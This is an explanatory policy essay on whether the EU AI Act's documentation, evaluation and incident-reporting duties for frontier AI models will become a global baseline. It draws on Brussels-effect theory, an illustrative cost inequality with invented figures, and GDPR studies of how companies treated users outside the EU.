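# Will EU AI Act Rules Become the Global Baseline for Frontier AI Documentation, Evaluation and Incident Reporting?

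## What the EU requires, and what a global baseline would mean

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Companies that supply the most capable of these models in the EU must document them, test them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

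Most frontier AI companies are based outside the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based in the United States, and several strong competitors are Chinese. France's Mistral is the best-known European developer. Each foreign company can follow the EU's rules everywhere, as some companies did with earlier EU rules on privacy and products, or it can keep one practice for the EU and another for the rest of the world. The choice matters most to people in countries that put few binding duties on AI developers, because companies that applied EU practice there would be testing their models to a standard that those countries' own governments have not set.

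Rules for models were a late addition to the law. Uuk (2026) recounts the history in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* from the perspective of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that lobbied for the model rules. The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, which left a gap for models that could serve thousands of uses. Negotiators did not agree on a separate regime for models until December 2023.

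### Two tiers of duties

General-purpose models fall into two tiers, the lower of which includes all of them. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers allows for exceptions, both among models that meet these criteria and among those that don't.

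Article 53 sets out the duties for this tier. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, show it to the AI Office on request, and give separate information to companies that build on the model. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties if it publishes the model's architecture, usage information and weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work). It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

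The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Open-source models in this tier are not exempt. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four additional duties. Providers must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

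Training compute usually determines whether a model belongs in the upper tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to belong there once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for the lower tier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as upper-tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

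It is not clear exactly how many companies this threshold covers. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a policy brief co-written with Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface, reported that the experts who drafted the EU's detailed guidance expected 5 to 15 providers in the upper tier at any time. It also reported that the threshold would have captured about 33 models in mid-2025. The gap between these figures is smaller than it looks because the first counts companies and the second counts models. The Commission can change the threshold and must do so when technology advances. If it raises the threshold, fewer companies will have upper-tier practices to apply abroad.

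The scope clause, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page, applies these rules to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include access through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. Even internal use can count, if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

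Under the AI Act, OpenAI has the same duties for models it sells in Europe as Mistral does, and a company that keeps a model off the EU market altogether has no duties for that model. The Act gives people outside the EU less protection. A dangerous use in Japan could become a risk at Union level, which the provider would then have to address, but nothing in Article 55 expressly entitles Japanese customers to the safeguards that European customers get.

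### The Code of Practice

Phrases such as "state of the art" give a company's lawyers little guidance. The EU normally fills such gaps with technical standards, but these take years to write, so it produced a stopgap for general-purpose models, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent scientists led the drafting, which took eleven months and involved about a thousand participants. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

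The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is for providers in the upper tier and corresponds to Article 55. This chapter calls for a Safety and Security Framework, in which the provider explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and for a Model Report to the AI Office on each model.

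Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still comply with the Act and show that it does so through "alternative adequate means" under Article 53. The Commission decides whether those means are adequate. A signatory can point to the Code instead, and the Commission will concentrate on whether it keeps to the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code adds that a company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Prović thought these advantages would make the Code the practical route for most companies, and this has mostly been true among the large American developers.

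### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were absent. The list had shrunk from the 26 companies that Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, but all seven that Kroet named, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, were still on it.

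Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused outright to sign the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also reports his prediction that the Code would throttle the development of frontier AI in Europe. His complaint about scope applies only to the Code, and Meta cannot opt out of the Act itself while it offers models in the EU. The European Commission lists Meta among the signatories of a separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content, so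 the company does not reject EU codes on principle.

Meta's obligations came into question again in October 2026, when it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, pointed out that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, on which the open-source exemption depends. But the exemption would help Meta little if the model belongs in the upper tier, as it almost certainly does if it really matches the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

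Signing the Code also doesn't necessarily mean that a company likes it. When Google's Kent Walker committed the company to signing, he warned that the Code risked slowing AI in Europe. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Chatham House believes many companies preferred signing to the legal and reputational risks of staying out. A company that signs under protest is more likely to be responding to the EU than one that already liked the rules.

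### When the rules apply

The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under Article 111 (amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

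An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The dates for the rules on models did not change. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests that the AI Office sent to model providers, on 24 August 2026, which included extra questions for those in the upper tier.

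This timetable limits the evidence, because the law carried no penalties before August 2026. There are only four months of evidence on how companies behave when they risk a fine.

### Four things that go by the name "Brussels effect"

The spread of EU rules beyond the EU is usually called the Brussels effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase for the EU's "unilateral power to regulate global markets", and other writers have since used it more broadly. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, criticises this loose usage and distinguishes between the legal reach of EU law, imitation by other legislatures, adoption by companies, and adoption through international agreements and standards. International agreements mostly matter here because governments then write them into national law, so they can be grouped with imitation. The possibility that companies would have behaved the same way without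 the EU needs to be considered separately.

The simplest case is legal reach, as when an American company documents a model because it sells the model in France. Greenleaf counts this as a Brussels effect, and it does show the EU governing a foreign company, but the rule still applies only to the European market.

Bradford mainly had in mind voluntary extension by companies, called the de facto effect. A company applies the EU rule to its operations in other countries, although no law there requires it, because market forces make that the better choice.

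The de jure effect occurs when another country models a law on the EU's and companies then obey that country's law. Greenleaf considers foreign legislatures' copying of EU privacy law one of the most important forms of the Brussels effect, and gives Chile as an example of a legislature drawing on the AI Act.

When a company appears to extend EU rules voluntarily, it may be following practices it would have adopted anyway. Before the Code existed, OpenAI and Anthropic had written their own policies for managing frontier risks, developers had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the G7 governments had agreed principles for advanced AI in their Hiroshima Process. Prović observes that all of these converge on risk management, model evaluation, cybersecurity and some outside scrutiny, and concludes that the drafters of the Code aimed less to export new rules than to give legal weight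 to norms already emerging. The copyright measures are the exception because they come from specifically European law. Prović works at the AI Office, and so had some reason to present the Code as uncontroversial while Washington was attacking it. But the earlier policies and commitments are on record, and they make it risky to credit the EU with every safety test that an American company runs.

### A test for a global baseline

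A rule counts as a global baseline if three things are true:

1. Developers follow it outside the EU.
2. They do so because of the EU.
3. Companies that have not signed the Code follow it too.

A company follows an EU rule outside the EU when it runs the same tests, keeps the same records and applies the same safeguards for users in countries such as Brazil or Japan. This doesn't require sending the AI Office a file on each country.

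Showing that the EU is the cause is harder. A company's own explanation and the timing of the change help, but the best evidence is probably the adoption of details specific to the Code. Prović notes that the Code is more prescriptive than the voluntary frameworks, with templates, timelines and specified risks. A company that checks all its models for dangerous capabilities may have been doing so for years, but if it adopts the Code's report format or timetable for a product it does not sell in Europe, the EU is the likely reason.

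Timing can also hide the EU's influence, because a practice may predate a rule but continue only because of it. For example, a company might have begun testing voluntarily in 2023, come under pressure to release models faster, and kept testing only because EU law had since made it compulsory. That should count as EU influence, though it will be difficult to prove from outside the company.

The condition about non-signatories matters because the companies that signed chose to, and some of them already did much of what is in the Code. A norm that only these companies follow is not a global baseline, and a competitor can undercut it. Meta and the Chinese developers are the obvious cases to watch. The Act applies to any model they place on the EU market, so their conduct with the models they offer elsewhere is more informative. xAI counts as a signatory for safety testing and incident reporting,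 but as a non-signatory for the documentation in the Transparency chapter.

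## When a company applies one standard everywhere

A company that follows an EU rule in Brazil or Japan usually does more than local law requires. The theory of the Brussels effect is mainly an attempt to explain why a profit-seeking company would choose to do so.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that companies extend EU rules to other markets only under particular conditions. There are five:

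1. The EU market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave it.
2. The EU has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write detailed rules and the institutions to enforce them.
3. EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules, so a company that meets them will usually satisfy other governments too.
4. The rules apply to inelastic targets, which cannot move away to escape them. Investors can take their capital to another country, but European consumers mostly stay in Europe.
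5. The company's product or conduct is non-divisible, which means that the company cannot split it between markets, or would lose money by doing so.

Market size, regulatory capacity and inelastic targets (ones that can't easily move to escape the rules) explain why a company complies in Europe. Strictness makes the EU standard higher than those elsewhere, so applying it abroad would change what the company does there. Only non-divisibility, the difficulty of keeping separate standards for separate markets, explains why the company would also follow the EU standard in Brazil.

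Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. Two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so the strictest competition authority in effect decides for the whole world. A website operator may be unable to tell which users are European. A chemicals manufacturer may find a second production line more expensive than making everything to the EU standard. In all these cases the company acts out of self-interest, and Bradford (2015) stressed in *Exporting standards* that market forces can therefore make EU standards global without treaties or the cooperation of other governments.

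For frontier AI, the first four conditions look mostly satisfied. The EU has about 450 million consumers. The AI Office has enforcement powers, although it has barely begun to use them, and a developer cannot escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters. The EU's rules on models are also unusually strict. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer, and found that none of the nineteen legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The sample did not include the United States or China.

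Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, is less sure that the EU's rules will be the strictest. The EU has only limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so another country could protect them more strongly, and a company that met the EU's rules would still fall short there. That could easily happen with AI used in hiring or policing. It is less of a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because few governments have written binding rules on them.

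Bradford and Almada also define "inelastic" differently. For Bradford it means that the targets of regulation cannot relocate, while for Almada it means that regulation does not much change demand for the product. Frontier AI fits Bradford's definition better. European customers will not move abroad to use a different chatbot, but customers outside the EU may well switch to a rival's model if EU rules make theirs slower or more likely to refuse requests.

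### From non-divisibility to the cost of splitting

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) keeps most of Bradford's list but replaces non-divisibility with the cost of differentiation. This is an improvement because a company can split almost any product at a price, while "non-divisible" suggests that splitting is either possible or impossible.

The cost of offering a separate version outside the EU depends heavily on whether it requires what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", which means changing a fundamental feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology. If an EU rule barred a certain kind of training data, a company that wanted a looser version for the rest of the world would have to fork before training began, then train, test, update and run two models for as long as it sold them. If the rule only required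 an on-screen notice, the company could add it for European users in the last week before launch.

Making separate versions of a product for different markets costs less when the versions already differ. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that companies would voluntarily apply Chinese rules elsewhere, because companies often make separate products for China already. By the same reasoning, each feature that an AI company withholds or changes in Europe makes it easier to treat Europe differently again.

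Lost customers are also a cost. If compliance makes a product more expensive or less useful, and customers are sensitive to this, the company has more reason to sell a non-compliant version outside the EU. It also has more reason to leave the EU market, which would leave it with no EU practice to extend to other countries.

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that companies would apply parts of the draft AI Act outside the EU, particularly large American companies with products in the draft's "high-risk" class. They thought the rules on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were especially likely to spread. They expected less spread in credit scoring and government uses of AI, where markets are more regional.

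The draft did not cover general-purpose models, which they called foundation models, but they suggested that developers might build some EU requirements into these models anyway so that their customers' products would comply by default. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but the final law is rather different. Article 55 now binds the leading developers directly, so the effect no longer depends on what their customers need.

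### The choice as an inequality

The company's choice comes down to three quantities, all of them measured outside the EU:

- D is the cost of running a separate, looser practice there.
- B is the benefit to the company of EU-grade practice there, for example because customers or insurers value it.
- N is the cost of applying EU practice there, including delay and legal exposure.

A company that keeps one practice everywhere pays N and gains B, so its net cost is N − B. A company that splits pays D. One practice is cheaper when N − B is less than D, which is the same as:

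D + B > N

The cost of complying inside Europe is left out because the company pays it either way. N is therefore close to zero for work that a company does once per model. If a developer has already spent €5 million testing a model for Europe and sells the identical model in Japan, it has tested the Japanese product too. For a task that the company has to repeat in every country, such as investigating complaints from local users, N grows with each new market.

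The figures below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. They cover one model over its commercial life, in millions of euros.

| EU practice | D | B | N | D + B | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed risk report filed with a regulator | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | EU only |
| Safeguard trained into the model | 30 | 5 | 12 | 35 | Same everywhere |
| Same safeguard as a separate filter | 2 | 5 | 12 | 7 | EU only |

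In a country that does not require the report, the "looser practice" is to send nothing, which costs almost nothing. Filing it there anyway would bring a little goodwill, but the company would have to pay lawyers to adapt the text and remove trade secrets, and more litigants and competitors could get hold of a candid account of the model's dangers. The company therefore files only in Europe. It would file elsewhere only if B rose from €0.4 million to more than €1.9 million.

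Now suppose the company has trained its model to refuse detailed help with making a dangerous virus. Some legitimate biologists outside Europe find the model less useful and leave, and the extra training delays the launch, so N is €12 million. But a version without the safeguard would need separate training, testing and server space, which would cost €30 million. Because that is more than N, the company would keep the European safeguard in the rest of the world even if B were zero.

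In the last row, the same safeguard is in a filter, a separate program that screens requests and answers. A company can switch the filter off for particular countries without changing the model. N and B are the same as before, but D falls from €30 million to €2 million, so the company now splits. Whether a company splits therefore depends on where engineers put the safeguard, and not only on whether the rule concerns safety. A company that expects to want a looser version later has some reason to choose the filter.

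Delay can also change the company's choice. If a competitor is moving fast, waiting a few weeks to launch outside Europe could cost €40 million, which would push N above D + B even for the trained safeguard. The company could avoid most of that delay without a second model by launching an early version elsewhere, finishing the EU's requirements, and launching in Europe a month later. Staggering the launch is a cheap way to split, but people outside Europe would be using the model before the company had finished the tests that EU law requires.

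### Underlying work and filings

The outcomes for the report and the safeguard differ because the report is a filing and the safeguard is part of the underlying work. The underlying work is the testing, record-keeping or monitoring, along with any changes the company makes as a result. A filing is the document it gives to a particular regulator. Under the Code of Practice, running an evaluation for biological weapons risk is underlying work, and the Model Report that describes the evaluation to the AI Office is a filing.

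A company can do the safety work once for all its users and report only to the EU's AI Office. A user in Brazil would still get most of the safety benefit, as long as she gets the same model with the same safeguards. But while the AI Office can read the report, ask questions and order corrections, her own government has to trust what the company tells it or rely on what the company publishes.

Filing also affects the work itself, because a team that knows a regulator will read its results is likely to test more carefully. If the model is the same everywhere, the extra care benefits everyone. A low rate of filing outside Europe is therefore weak evidence against a Brussels effect. Evidence that companies did the underlying work only for Europe would be stronger.

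Some of the underlying work, like filing, can be limited to Europe. Much of the monitoring for incidents takes place country by country after the launch, and a company could monitor its European users more closely than others. It could also respond to an evaluation finding by fixing only its European service. Work on a shared model reaches other countries automatically only when the company changes the model itself or software that serves everyone.

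### Is AI compliance divisible?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that companies can vary AI compliance by market much more easily than they could vary compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasoning, companies rebuilt their systems for collecting, storing and processing data to comply with the GDPR, and then had no economic reason to maintain a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer, however, can sell the identical model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures that come with it. It can give European customers full documentation and others the legal minimum at little extra cost, because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

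M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety from a Global South perspective, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October 2025. The argument, which Schwab and colleagues also summarise, is that the safety measures in the Code of Practice all apply to the model, not to the products companies build around it. Iradukunda argues that signatories will follow the Code everywhere because making a different model for each market would cost too much.

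Christoph and Iradukunda both start from the fact that companies sell one model worldwide. Christoph concludes that only the paperwork has to vary, while Iradukunda concludes that safety measures cannot. They are mostly talking about different duties. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, where the EU's demands for risk reduction may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda is mainly concerned with these models. They still disagree about whether the Code already requires such changes or only might one day.

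Iradukunda's "throughout" is too strong. Model Reports and incident reports are filings, and a company can meet some demands for safeguards with filters, identity checks or access limits that vary by country. But Christoph's picture of a documentation layer understates what the Act's upper tier requires. Developers have to evaluate the model, and an evaluation of a shared model covers every market. They also have to protect the model from theft. Protecting only the European copies adds little security, because a thief could copy the same weights from a poorly guarded server in Ohio.

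In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) partly support Iradukunda's side. They note that training a general-purpose model takes so much data and computing power that few companies can do it, and most others build on those companies' models. A small developer cannot make an EU-specific version of a model it only rents, and even a large one might find separate infrastructure for Europe too expensive to maintain. They contrast this with custom-built systems for governments, which suppliers already tailor to each customer and can easily split into EU and non-EU versions.

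Timing may matter as much as the content of the rules. Christoph thinks the EU can influence the design of frontier models only if it specifies its requirements early enough. This is early forking from the regulator's side. If a developer learns of a requirement before training, building it into a single model is often the cheapest response. If it learns afterwards, it will look for an add-on, which it can restrict to Europe. Christoph also warned that companies without detailed guidance build temporary compliance systems based on their own reading of the law, and that these systems then become expensive to unify. A company that has already built two systems has paid much of D in the inequality, so only the cost of running both still counts against the split.

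Companies could also reuse EU filings in more countries than the invented example suggests, if the EU designed the filings for that. In February 2026, Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* described a compliance team that has to choose between a package for Europe alone and one that regulators in other countries could also use. He proposed a standard summary of each evaluation, listing the model version, how much access the testers had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, the statistical tests they used and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read it and decide whether the testing was good enough. If the AI Office accepted reports in any format, each country would design its own template and the same team might have to prepare five packages.

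This would lower N, because the company could reuse the European document almost unchanged. It would also raise D, but only where other regulators demand something. Where they demand nothing, the company can skip the report altogether, and even a very convenient template may not persuade it to file one. Christoph's proposal is therefore most promising for countries that want assurance about imported AI but do not want to design their own system. He concedes that countries with ambitions to build AI may prefer their own frameworks even at a higher cost.

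The Code could also spread if people come to treat it as a description of what a careful developer does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's Safety and Security chapter might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations for frontier AI. This would work through B, because customers and others would start to expect developers to meet the EU standard. It could happen even if companies could cheaply apply different standards in different places.

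### Forecasts of a narrower effect

Alex Engler's assessment of the draft Act, *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022), was more cautious than Siegmann and Anderljung's. He expected a strong effect on AI inside manufactured goods such as medical devices, because running two production lines is expensive. Even there, he thought foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone.

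Engler noted that software is far easier to change than a factory production line, and he distinguished platforms from local products. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, so a European part would be hard to isolate. A company that builds hiring software makes different models for different clients, often in different languages, and could follow the Act only for its European clients.

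He also expected companies to apply only some of the requirements worldwide. A developer that has written logging software may as well use it everywhere, because the logs are useful and keeping them costs little. Human oversight and quality management cost money for each system, so many companies would not provide them outside the EU. This distinction between one-off and recurring costs is probably the most useful part of his forecast for frontier models. A frontier model resembles LinkedIn, because a company trains it once and offers it worldwide. The staff who monitor its use, answer complaints and investigate incidents are a recurring expense, and a company can easily concentrate them where the law requires them.

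The inequality applies only to companies that sell in Europe. Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for social media and online shopping, partly because many countries now want their own language models and AI companies. A national champion that sells only at home never has to decide whether to extend EU practice to other markets. For now, this limits the number of developers that follow EU rules more than it limits the number of people who use models from developers that do.

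Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that AI regulation is best understood as a contest to set the world's rules. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which independent governments face a common problem and none of them knows the best solution. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to work. On this view, the EU and other countries would influence each other about equally. Their practices might converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ.

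Crum thinks AI fits this theory mainly because its risks are much less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, and because the Act is procedural and open-ended, with much of its content still to come. The drafting of the Code fits his account well, since the drafters took up practices that developers and other governments had already adopted. He also doubts that the AI market will be as concentrated as the market for internet platforms, but this is less persuasive for frontier AI, because the upper tier is likely to cover so few companies.

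His theory is mainly about governments, so it does not replace the company's calculation, but it does change how to interpret the result. If OpenAI tests a model the same way in Europe and Japan, the method may have begun in a company laboratory and passed through a British government institute before reaching the Code. The EU could still be the reason the company keeps using the method, but that is a smaller achievement than inventing a rule and exporting it.

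### What product-safety law leaves out

Almada and Radu question whether other countries would benefit if companies extended EU rules to them, as most of this debate assumes. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the AI Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product-safety law. Those methods treat a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works tolerably well for an exploding battery, but badly for harms that are hard to quantify and for practices that do little damage each time but a lot when they accumulate.

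Almada and Radu worry that the gaps will spread along with the rules. Engineers will work on the requirements they can translate into software tests and neglect the vaguer ones. Customers and foreign governments may take compliance with EU law as proof that a system respects people's rights, even though the law never required a proper test of that. Almada and Radu call this a side effect, and it gets worse as the Brussels effect gets stronger.

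The criticism applies most directly to the Act's rules on particular uses of AI, which closely follow product-safety law. It is weaker for model evaluations, because tests can detect harms such as helping someone make a virus. But the duties on models also cover systemic risks to fundamental rights, which are harder to test for. A company that used its virus tests everywhere but limited its work on discrimination to Europe could truthfully claim to follow EU methods worldwide.

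### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Outsiders can easily test part of the divisibility dispute. A researcher could send the same dangerous requests to the same product from France and Brazil and compare the answers. If the product refused in France but helped in Brazil, the company would have found a way to split its safeguards, as one would expect from Christoph's argument. Identical refusals would support Iradukunda on divisibility, but they would not prove that the EU was the cause.

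Launch dates are also evidence of whether developers apply one standard everywhere. If they regularly release models in the United States several weeks before Europe, and finish their EU evaluations in between, the evaluations are not a worldwide condition of release. If they launch everywhere on the same day, after the same tests, delay has probably not been enough of a burden to make them stagger their launches. The claim about early requirements can be tested by checking whether developers meet rules that arrive after training by changing the shared model or by adding a filter for Europe.

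If Crum is right, the EU will learn from others as well as teach them. The Code is reviewed every two years, and the first review could show whether the EU adopts methods from foreign regulators and institutes. If Almada and Radu are right, companies will extend the tests that are easy to score to models sold outside Europe but leave out the work on rights. Researchers could check this against what companies publish about those models.

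D is the hardest quantity to observe. When a company keeps one practice everywhere, outsiders can't see what a second one would have cost, and the company's own estimate may be self-serving. A change in EU law would provide better evidence. If the EU dropped a requirement and developers then abandoned the practice in every country, it would be fairly clear that the EU requirement had been the reason they kept it.

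## What happened with earlier EU rules

Under several earlier EU laws, companies had to choose between following one practice worldwide and keeping a separate one for the EU. The best evidence comes from privacy, because the GDPR took effect on a single day, 25 May 2018, and researchers could compare what companies did before and after. The researchers disagree about how much changed outside Europe. There are no comparable before-and-after counts for the rules on electronics, chemicals and smartphones, but it is easy to see which products companies sold where.

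### Three studies of the GDPR that disagree

The GDPR lets people see the data that companies hold on them and have it corrected or deleted. It also limits what companies may collect. It covers companies based in the EU, wherever their customers are, and foreign companies that target or monitor people in the EU. A company is not covered only when both it and the person it is dealing with are outside the EU. If it still follows the GDPR for that person, it does so voluntarily, so these are the cases that can show a de facto effect.

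*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. It counted the third-party domains each site contacted as its homepage loaded. These are servers run by other companies, often advertisers or analytics services, which can use the contact to track the visitor. About 62% of the sites were based outside the EU and showed no sign of an EU audience in their web address, language or traffic.

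Just after the GDPR took effect, EU sites with EU audiences contacted 7.6% fewer third-party domains, while sites not subject to the law contacted 2.2% fewer. In a sample this large, the second drop is very unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to only roughly a third of a domain per site, from an average of about 15. By November 2018, these sites were contacting more third parties than before the GDPR.

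Third-party cookies, which recognise a returning visitor, are a better measure of personal data. They fell by 3.1% on sites outside the law but returned to their old level within months, while the reduction lasted on sites the law covered. From October 2018 cookies fell everywhere, but Apple and Mozilla had just released browsers that blocked many of them, so the law probably caused little of that decline.

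Peukert and colleagues treat the initial drop as a hint of a Brussels effect. They warn that strong causal claims are difficult because the GDPR could have influenced every group of websites they studied. Many foreign companies did not know whether the law applied to them. A website owner in Ohio with a few German readers may have removed trackers for fear of a fine. That would be closer to an effect of the law's legal reach than to a decision to treat all users alike.

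Removing a tracker takes a few minutes. Giving users enforceable rights is a bigger commitment, and here the evidence for a Brussels effect is weaker. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, collected weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 websites between November 2017 and October 2019, including 357 of the sites most visited in the United States. (The "California effect" is an older name for much the same idea, after the belief that carmakers built all their American cars to California's emission standards.)

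The American policies grew by about 17% between April and July 2018, mostly within two weeks of the GDPR's start date. But the policies of the European sites grew by about 60%, and 133 of the 357 American sites added no new text.

Frankenreiter then had 150 of the American policies checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements, seven of which were rights for users. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites met more than half of the requirements for their European users, but only 10 did for their American users. The difference was usually deliberate. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but limited its list of rights to users in Europe. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European websites on 22 May 2018 and left the American one unchanged. WhatsApp also kept its old American policy, although its owner, Facebook, had changed its own policy worldwide.

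Google and Facebook are the usual examples of companies that applied the GDPR globally. ProMarket's summary of Frankenreiter's paper describes them as outliers.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, reached a very different result. They compared the privacy policies on companies' US-facing and EU-facing websites and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. They think the cost of following different standards within one company explains this. They found no support for the theory that companies extended the GDPR because they feared a fine if an American policy turned out to cover a European.

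Distinguishing policy documents from the rights they grant resolves part of the conflict. A company can show everyone the same policy but give the rights in it only to Europeans, as Pinterest did, so the 75% figure does not mean that three quarters of companies treated Americans like Europeans. In *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview about the 177-company study, Davis said that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR, and Marotta-Wurgler said that companies were more likely to extend terms that were cheap to honour. Both points fit Frankenreiter's results.

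### Did the cost of separation matter?

The researchers still disagree about why some companies extended European rights to Americans. Frankenreiter tested the cost explanation on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. The more visitors a site had, the more likely it was to give Americans and Europeans the same rights. If companies did this because separate systems are expensive to build, small sites would be expected to do it more often, since a large site can spread the expense over more users. The share of a site's visitors who came from Europe made no clear difference.

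The type of business mattered a lot. Frankenreiter's model predicted a probability of about 24% that a fairly small online shop in this group would treat everyone alike, and about 81% for a dating site of the same size. It can't be much harder for a dating site to tell Americans from Europeans, but its customers have stronger reasons to care about privacy. He suggests that customer demand explains much of this, and that the largest companies may also have wanted to persuade American politicians that no new law was needed. In terms of the inequality D + B > N, he thinks companies extended rights because B was high, while D was usually low.

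Seventy websites is a small sample for this purpose, and Marotta-Wurgler and Davis have a finding that suggests a different explanation. The strongest predictor in their data was whether the company had a physical presence in the EU. They suspect that professional networks inside the company are responsible. For example, a European lawyer who thinks the GDPR is important might tell her American colleagues and share her templates with them. Rules would then spread rather informally and with little effort. The same could easily happen at AI developers with offices in Dublin, Paris or Munich, where staff who prepare documents for the AI Office talk to engineers in California.

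The studies' findings also differ on the effect of company size. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular websites cut their trackers most, while the top thousand barely changed. The findings may differ because a small site can remove an advertising tool it hardly uses, but only a large company has the staff to answer requests from users all over the world.

### What happened when people asked for their data

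Neither Frankenreiter nor Marotta-Wurgler and Davis could observe whether companies followed their privacy policies. Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021) tested companies' behaviour directly in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*. In April and May 2018, they had volunteers in Canada and the EU ask 35 airlines and social media companies for copies of their personal data. They compared the responses with those from two similar exercises in 2013.

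Twenty companies received requests from both a European and a Canadian, and 12 of them sent both people the same or nearly the same answer. Of the other eight, four were more helpful to the European and four to the Canadian. Overall, the statistical model gave an 82% probability that answers not covered by EU law had improved since 2013, compared with 91% for answers that were covered.

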